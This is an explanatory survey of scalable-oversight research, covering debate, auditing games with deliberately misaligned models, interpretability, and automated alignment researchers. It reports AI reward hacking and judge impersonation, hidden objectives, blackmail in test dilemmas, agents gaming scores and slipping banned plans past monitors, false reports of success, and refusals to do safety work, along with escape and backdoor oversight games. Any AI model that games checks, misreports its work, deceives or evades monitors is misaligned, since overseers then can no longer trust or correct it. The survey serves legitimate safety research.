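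The 2026 results are more encouraging for human judges than for AI ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. They selected participants so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where chance is 50%, while consultancy did not help. Pooling several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave a larger improvement, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

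Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They tested five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles, with a critic free to agree or disagree with the proposed answer. Debate helped in three pairs, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so the benefit came almost entirely from a single critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. If this explanation is right, a superhuman critic would easily have the necessary advantage over a human judge, but it would be harder to ensure that the judge could check the critic's claims.

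Weak judges may do better when AI models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did slightly worse. Reaching a consensus doesn't protect against mistakes that both models make.

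### Training a model under debate

None of these experiments trained the debaters, although the original argument is about what training would produce. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. The model solved problems and, in a separate role, criticised the solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it accepted the solution six times, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

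When trained without a critic, the solver learned reward hacking, which means getting high rewards by exploiting the judge's errors. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver kept its peak accuracy of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with training on correct answers, so debate recovered 45% of the gap between those two scores. This figure is not comparable with the weak-to-strong PGRs because the lower score comes from training with an unaided judge.

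The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, though a word limit can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. The researchers think critics will probably learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them.

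### When the capability gap grows

The judges in these experiments were not far below the models they judged. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens with larger gaps. They had models play four games between an overseer and an adversary, and rated both with Elo, the scoring system used in chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

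They then worked out how skill in each game changed with general ability, measured by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They used this to estimate an overseer's chances against a system rated 400 points higher.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
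| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These estimates already account for intermediate overseers, as in the chain of agents that Bowkis and colleagues describe. They fall further for stronger systems.

Debate did best because judges improved with general ability while the debaters' success hardly changed. But Engels and colleagues modelled their debates on the two-answer design of Kenton and colleagues, in which a judge who guesses is right half the time in a single debate. They also assumed that the debaters oppose each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. The other games were also crude, since people could often see the backdoors easily and the escapes were role-play. The percentages therefore predict real failure rates poorly, but they give a reason to keep the gap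 in ability between overseer and system small.

### Use in production

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) reported no documented case of a frontier company using such protocols in production. Two company experiments came close, but both were research projects. CriticGPT worked on data from ChatGPT's own training pipeline, and Google DeepMind trained a highly capable model under debate. Because the report covers only what companies have made public, a company could be using one of these methods without outsiders knowing. Even DeepMind's debate paper relies on a proprietary dataset and training algorithm.

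Companies do use AI to review AI work in a looser sense. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who placed Anthropic at a stage of AI adoption where automatic reviews are among the safeguards and people step in only for exceptions. They also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who said that staff had no real choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read the first one's output. Such reviews can cover more work than people can read, but they partly replace human judgement, which scalable oversight is meant to strengthen.

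The published results give companies only a modest reason to adopt debate. In DeepMind's experiment, debate raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points but took more training steps to reach that peak. In mathematics, where correct answers are available, training on them directly worked better. The methods would be most valuable for work without known correct answers, such as open-ended research. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate carry over to such work.

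## Training misaligned models on purpose to test detection methods

Weak labels, critique and debate are ways to train a model to behave well, but the good behaviour might be superficial. In July 2023, OpenAI therefore planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside a model, then train misaligned models on purpose to confirm that the search caught the worst kinds of misalignment. The company said any solution had to include evidence that would convince other researchers. In a footnote, it warned that future models might detect and undermine supervision during training.

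Researchers can check whether an audit works by running it on a model they deliberately misaligned, much as they would check a blood test on patients with a confirmed diagnosis. If the audit misses most such models, a negative result is weak evidence that any other model is aligned.

### One motive behind dozens of habits

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic turned this idea into an auditing game. A red team trains a specific flaw into a model, and auditors who haven't been told what it is try to find it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reports that human research teams played first, against a model trained to hide its goal.

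That model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that it put chocolate in every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions, among dozens of other odd habits. To win, an auditor had to name the single motivation behind these habits, and listing them all was not enough. Among other methods, the red team trained the model on machine-written documents, a method that later studies copied.

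In Anthropic's earlier experiments with this game, some interpretability tools let auditors win by helping them trace the odd habits to the training data that caused them. A developer auditing a real model may not be able to do this, because the harmful data might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

The game is also hard to repeat with people. Auditors cannot play again once they have learned the answer, their skill varies, and there are too few experts to produce reliable statistics.

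### Audits run by AI agents

In July 2025, Anthropic responded by having AI agents play the game. Its investigator agent could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it guessed from the model's internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model. The agent found the hidden motivation in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on early guesses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers had used this game while developing it.

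Another agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once and brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person still had to review the many transcripts it flagged. An agent that wrote tests for a specified behaviour distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it in 88% of runs.

A 42% success rate gives limited reassurance. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 6%:

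0.1 × 0.58 / (0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9) ≈ 0.06

An audit that caught 90% of such goals would bring it down to about 1%.

A single target model could be an unusual case, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, and instilled each in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using a milder and a stricter method.

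An investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Answers that the investigator begins and the model continues, in batches | 51.6% |
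| User messages that the model writes itself, in batches | 53.2% |
| Plain text that the model continues outside the chat format, in batches | 58.0% |

For the batch tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts at once. The same techniques did not help at all when the investigator had to write its own prompts.

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in over 80% of runs against models trained on documents. The gains from tools were modest against models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared when those models had also received the stricter training against confessing. A developer who tested auditing tools only on document-trained models would have overestimated the tools' effectiveness.

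Detection also varied by behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator identified a preoccupation with animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it identified the first in 37 runs and the second in 41, so each approach partly compensates for the other's weaknesses.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but did not improve the investigator's results. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it could not tell the evidence from noise or interpret it. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so better investigators may reduce this problem.

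### Reading a model's internal activity

Questioning a model can reveal only what it is disposed to show, so interpretability researchers look inside the network. As a language model processes text, each of its simulated neurons takes a numerical value, called its activation. Developers can record all the activations, but they aren't labeled with their meanings.

Researchers first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, such as cats, and did not find them. In 2023, many adopted the explanation that combinations of neurons represent concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blog guide from September 2026, illustrates this with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 active together might mean cat, while 1 and 3 might mean chair, and 2 and 3 bread. With 10,000 neurons there are about 50 million pairs, too many for people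 to catalogue by hand, so researchers had other AI systems do it.

One tool for finding these combinations is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at a time. This restriction pushes each feature towards a single recognisable meaning. In a simple model with 512 neurons, researchers found a feature that seemed to represent God.

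The method worked less well on real language models. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and a feature labeled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. These features generally detected lies no better than simpler methods did. In *AuditBench*, they gave the investigator little help with any type of model.

One of the simpler methods is the linear probe. A researcher records activations while the model processes text about cats and averages them, which might give (0.8, 0, 0.35) for three neurons. A new set of activations (a₁, a₂, a₃) then gets a score:

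score = 0.8 × a₁ + 0 × a₂ + 0.35 × a₃

Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) score 0.70, while (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08. The same approach gives a lie detector when the examples are honest and deceptive answers instead of cats. It takes little compute, but someone has to know what to look for and have examples of it.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding such a pattern to its activations or subtracting it. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more broadly. While studying this effect, OpenAI found an internal pattern that it called a misaligned persona. The model became less aligned when OpenAI strengthened the pattern and more aligned when OpenAI weakened it. The company suggested that watching for this pattern during training could give early warning of misalignment.

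Results like these changed what the teams work on. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on safety problems where it could measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to work on a Claude model in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods.

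Anthropic's team made a similar change, which Jack Lindsey explained a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may catch fewer problems. Lindsey also cites a growing need to investigate real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on outside computers. These investigations often depend on knowing what led the model to act as it did.

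The Jacobian lens, a 2026 method for translating activations into words, estimates how activity partway through a model affects what comes later, averages that effect over many positions in text, and uses the average to read out concepts. If a user asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the lens might show "France" before the model answers "Paris". Some positions add mostly noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described a version that groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they presented the work as preliminary.

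The natural language autoencoder produces whole sentences. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone:

activation → explanation → rebuilt activation

Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Anthropic tested the method on the auditing game without giving the auditor access to the data that had planted the motivation. The auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations, and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The method also helped researchers find the training data that had made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer some English questions in other languages. Anthropic has since used it in audits of models before release.

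The explanations can be wrong, because the reward depends on rebuilding the numbers and nobody can directly check whether the text describes them truthfully. One explanation mentioned a phrase about a white jacket that was nowhere in the original text. Readers can catch an error like that, but statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to check. The method also takes too much computation to run on every part of a long transcript, since it writes hundreds of tokens (pieces of text) for each activation it reads.

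Some researchers still hope for a full map of a model's internals. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that neurons are much easier to understand than the field had concluded. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, he estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, called the work solid but in some ways overstated, partly because the 90% is not directly comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7%. Correctly labeling most neurons would still not explain how they combine to produce a goal.

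### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. A red team plants the flaw by training the model on a single theme, which can leave an unusually clear trace. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research in which simple interpretability techniques recovered what some document-trained models had been trained on. Wen and colleagues provide direct evidence for the objection, since their detector worked on deliberate sabotage but not on the misleading model that ordinary RLHF had produced. Anthropic itself calls its auditing game a toy model of misalignment.

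The usual argument for planting flaws is that researchers need a known answer to count what an audit misses. Failure on a planted flaw is therefore strong evidence against a method, while success is weaker evidence for it. Varying how the flaws are planted, as *AuditBench* did, shows which successes depend on one kind of training. Anthropic's agents also found unplanned behaviours in Claude 4 before its release, so they can work on natural flaws too, though nobody knows how many they missed.

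Researchers can also make the flaw arise in a way closer to how a company might produce a misaligned model by accident. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. Many of the tasks were badly designed or impossible, so cheating was often the way to score well. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated on graded tasks but did no worse than the normal version on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, but it could go along with the same kinds of request when researchers presented them as graded tasks.

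Hacker Opus would have passed an audit made up of ordinary requests. Models are also getting better at recognising tests in general, so good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

### How far alignment training carries over

No audit covers every situation, so a developer also needs to know whether a model that behaves well in the tested situations will also behave well in others. Bad behaviour sometimes spreads widely. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began recommending theft and expired medicines in unrelated conversations. Hacker Opus's misbehaviour, by contrast, was confined to grading.

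In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how good behaviour spreads, using fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude 4's safety training had been mostly ordinary chats, and the researchers think the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, including from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

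Researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant declined the unethical option. This lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example answers also reasoned about ethics and values, and to about 1% when they used nearly three times as much of this data.

A very different dataset matched that result with one twenty-eighth as much text. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

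Training a model on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve its results on separate automated audits, but training it on the advice dataset did. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. Training directly on a test can therefore make the test less useful for finding problems without fixing most of them.

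OpenAI has also reported that training in one area can improve a model's behavior in others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* (June 2026), the company added a small share of realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Its results on health questions improved even when the training included no health or science conversations.

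Lindsey gave a less favourable assessment in December 2026, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data and reported the ones that worked best, mostly on smaller models and a limited set of scenarios. They acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. They also do not fully understand why some kinds of training data work better than others, which limits how well they can predict the effect of the same training in a new setting.

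## Using AI systems as alignment researchers

Finding out which kinds of training carry over to new situations takes many experiments, and few people have the skills to run them. In July 2023, OpenAI planned to hand most of this work to an automated alignment researcher. Jan Leike explained why in his interview with Filan.

He argued that people would only have to align a system about as capable as themselves. That system would first align a somewhat better version of itself, which would then align its own successor. He thought people could rely on the results because checking alignment research is easier than producing it. A company could also get more of these AI researchers just by buying more chips.

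Leike expected AI systems to become good at ordinary engineering, such as coding and running experiments, because the whole industry wanted that. His team's task was to automate the work specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiment would improve scalable oversight. If AI took over 99% of the tasks, he said, researchers would get about 100 times as much done. That figure assumes that the remaining tasks take only 1% of the original working time. If the AI's share took no time at all, the limit would be:

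speed-up = 1 / (share of the original working time that people still spend)

If checking the AI's work takes 10% of the time the research originally took, research can never go more than ten times faster, however many chips the company buys. Anthropic has run into this limit in programming, where human code review became the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

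### The circularity objection

Filan raised a common criticism of the plan. A system that can advance alignment research has to be intelligent, creative, good at planning and well informed about how AI systems go wrong, and these same abilities would make it dangerous if it were misaligned. Filan asked what problems would be left for such a system to solve if people could already make it trustworthy.

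Leike answered that aligning a superintelligence is a much bigger job than aligning an automated researcher. The researcher would do a narrow range of work in roughly the way a person would, whereas a superintelligence would work on everything, much faster and at a much larger scale. People would also want stronger evidence that they had aligned a superintelligence, perhaps even mathematical guarantees. He thought nobody could predict the order in which models would acquire skills, so developers should measure dangerous skills, such as the ability to copy themselves out of the company, separately from useful ones.

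He also thought that the system would not need long-term goals. Developers could give it small tasks, such as suggesting an experiment to follow up on a paper, and combine the results. In training, a person would judge whether each suggestion looked good, so nobody would have to wait years for the outcome. This approach would make the system less capable, but it would not have to compete with other companies' products.

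Filan replied that even choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole problem. Leike suggested putting that wider context in the prompt. A person must still decide whether the suggested experiment is a good one, so the strength of the circularity objection depends largely on how well people can recognise good research. If they can recognise it, they can train a useful assistant without having solved alignment first. Otherwise, they will train it to produce research that looks good, which is the problem with RLHF that the assistant was supposed to solve.

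### Experiments in which agents could raise a score

The published successes so far come from problems where nobody has to make that judgement during the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong generalization, in which AI agents tried to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR). Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 each had a workspace and access to a shared forum and a server that scored any method they submitted. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student model had 4 billion.

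Two human researchers spent seven days improving four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They developed their methods on chat data. On other tasks, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but worsened coding performance.

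Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one method there, with simple scoring, so better methods might still transfer. But it warned that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and datasets they work with.

Some agents also raised the score without improving supervision. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student give that answer. Another was supposed to predict whether programs were correct, but instead ran them against tests and read off the results. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

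In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a problem closer to a developer's everyday work. The agents had to find training methods that would reduce ten known failures in small open models.

| Failure | What the model does | Model the agents trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
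| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request hidden behind a trick | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in a document or a tool's output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an unnecessary advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it has internally marked as false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
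| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, starting from a literature survey that other agents had written. They repeated this cycle:

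1. An agent proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
2. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's answers.
3. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result where all five agents can see it.

Each cycle was a fresh session, with a file of notes carrying over what the agent had tried. This is close to the small, separate tasks Leike had proposed.

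Public benchmarks made success measurable. For each one, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. With shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1, or about 0.25. If a method brings no improvement on just one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities. The variety of benchmarks was important because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

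For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and almost always reduced the bad behaviour in conversations run by the automated auditor Petri.

For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

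The comparison was uneven because the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what they find. In the search itself, agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

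Another test bears on Leike's claim that each model could help align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment-related training and was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and the audit covered only failures that people already knew how to look for.

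The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score through random variation. In others, an agent imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewing model. None of the confirmed cases of cheating became a reported method. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that pursued high scores more aggressively might tamper with the scoring itself.

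### Judging which research is worth doing

Before building a benchmark, researchers must decide which failure is worth measuring and find a way to measure it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on this kind of decision by asking them to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

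The experts often disagreed with each other. Their estimated agreement was 53% before discussion, and 68% afterwards for judgements they were strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and raised estimated agreement to 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60% of these pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Almost all the models scored within the range that chance could explain.

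Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell which models have better judgement.

The benchmark measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs that answered different research questions, scoring 69%. When two proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

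Models do much better at designing experiments once someone has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent did the implementation. With 40 chip-hours for experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 exceeded the expert baseline at about one thirtieth of the cost. But the tasks were easy to verify, progress came mainly from optimising known approaches rather than finding new ones, and the benchmark does not test how well models choose problems.

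*IdeaTaste* (2026) does cover that choice, in four research areas. Its researchers gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models proposed many of the same topics and methods but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers went on to pursue. Expert reviewers who did not know which proposals were AI-written gave the lowest ratings to those with no human counterpart, which suggests that these proposals did not differ from the published work because they were better. AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so a reviewer who is influenced by good presentation would tend to overrate them.

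Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for poor judgement by running many cheap experiments and keeping what works. Its own results support this when a score identifies what works. Without such a score, someone still has to evaluate the ideas, and Anthropic expects evaluation to become the main bottleneck.

### Errors that reviewers do not catch

The agents could also sabotage the research on purpose. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested for this by using four frontier models as coding assistants on safety research. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to engage with the work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent sabotages the research, because the agents could still produce a convincing but wrong case that the next model is safe.

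People may find an AI system's mistakes harder to catch than a colleague's for several reasons. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. Later work may rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

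AI models already misreport their work, especially on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models failed to mention known obstacles more often than the older GPT-6 Astra did. People can still catch many of these errors, but fewer as the work becomes harder to check.

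The risk also depends on who chooses the measurements. People now design metrics such as PGR, and agents try to improve their scores on them. If agents design the metrics too, a flaw in one metric will affect every later study that uses it.

Sound studies can together support a wrong conclusion if they share a source of error. Suppose 100 studies estimate how often a new model will be dishonest, each with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 percentage points. If the errors are independent, averaging the estimates reduces the typical error to 10 / √100 = 1 percentage point.

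But suppose all 100 studies use the same flawed honesty test. Each error then has a shared part, typically 6 points, and a separate part, typically 8 points. These still combine to 10 points for a single study, since √(6² + 8²) = 10. Averaging reduces only the separate part:

typical error of the average = √(6² + 8²/100) ≈ 6.05 points

Even a million studies would leave an error of about 6 points. If the 100 studies averaged 3%, a safety report that treated them as independent would estimate the true rate at between about 1% and 5%. Allowing for the shared error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15%.

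Human researchers share assumptions, but copies of one model also share training and internal parameters. In both experiments with automated researchers, the agents converged. In Anthropic's experiment, agents that began without different starting points quickly settled on similar ideas. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic training approach. This convergence did not harm a search with reliable scores, but it makes agreement among many agents weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent researchers.

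Bowkis and colleagues do not think existing forms of scalable oversight solve this problem. Debate can help a person check one claim in an argument, but it does not show how much uncertainty two studies share. A safety assessment could instead rest on a few key studies, but people would then have to trust the agent that selected them. Training agents on easier tasks has a similar difficulty. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, but this would help only to the extent that those tests measure honesty.

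They propose experiments that would show how serious the problem is. Researchers could have agents continue projects that people have already finished, then compare the agents' conclusions with those the people reached. The projects would need to be too recent to be in the agents' training data. Researchers could also have one team hide errors in a set of papers and count how many another team finds with AI help.

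Checking research may well be easier than producing it, as Leike said, but the amount of research to check matters too. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

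Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI-produced work could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too hard for experts to understand. They found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while reviewers' comments per line had fallen. They propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors select a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If those people can't explain it, any work that depends on it would stop until they can.

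### Compute in place of staff

A company short of experienced alignment researchers could buy compute to run AI agents that do much of the experimental work. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training. The company would still need people who can find new failures, build tests for them and judge what the results mean, because these skills are harder to replace.

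Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person does not have to understand the result.

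The term "leads" comes from a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In more than 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, AI did at least large parts of a task under close human direction, which is the level below "leads". Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. The company based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledged that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

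The 26% covers both capabilities and safety research, and it measures who does the work rather than how much faster it goes. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the speed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Globaia's summary, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

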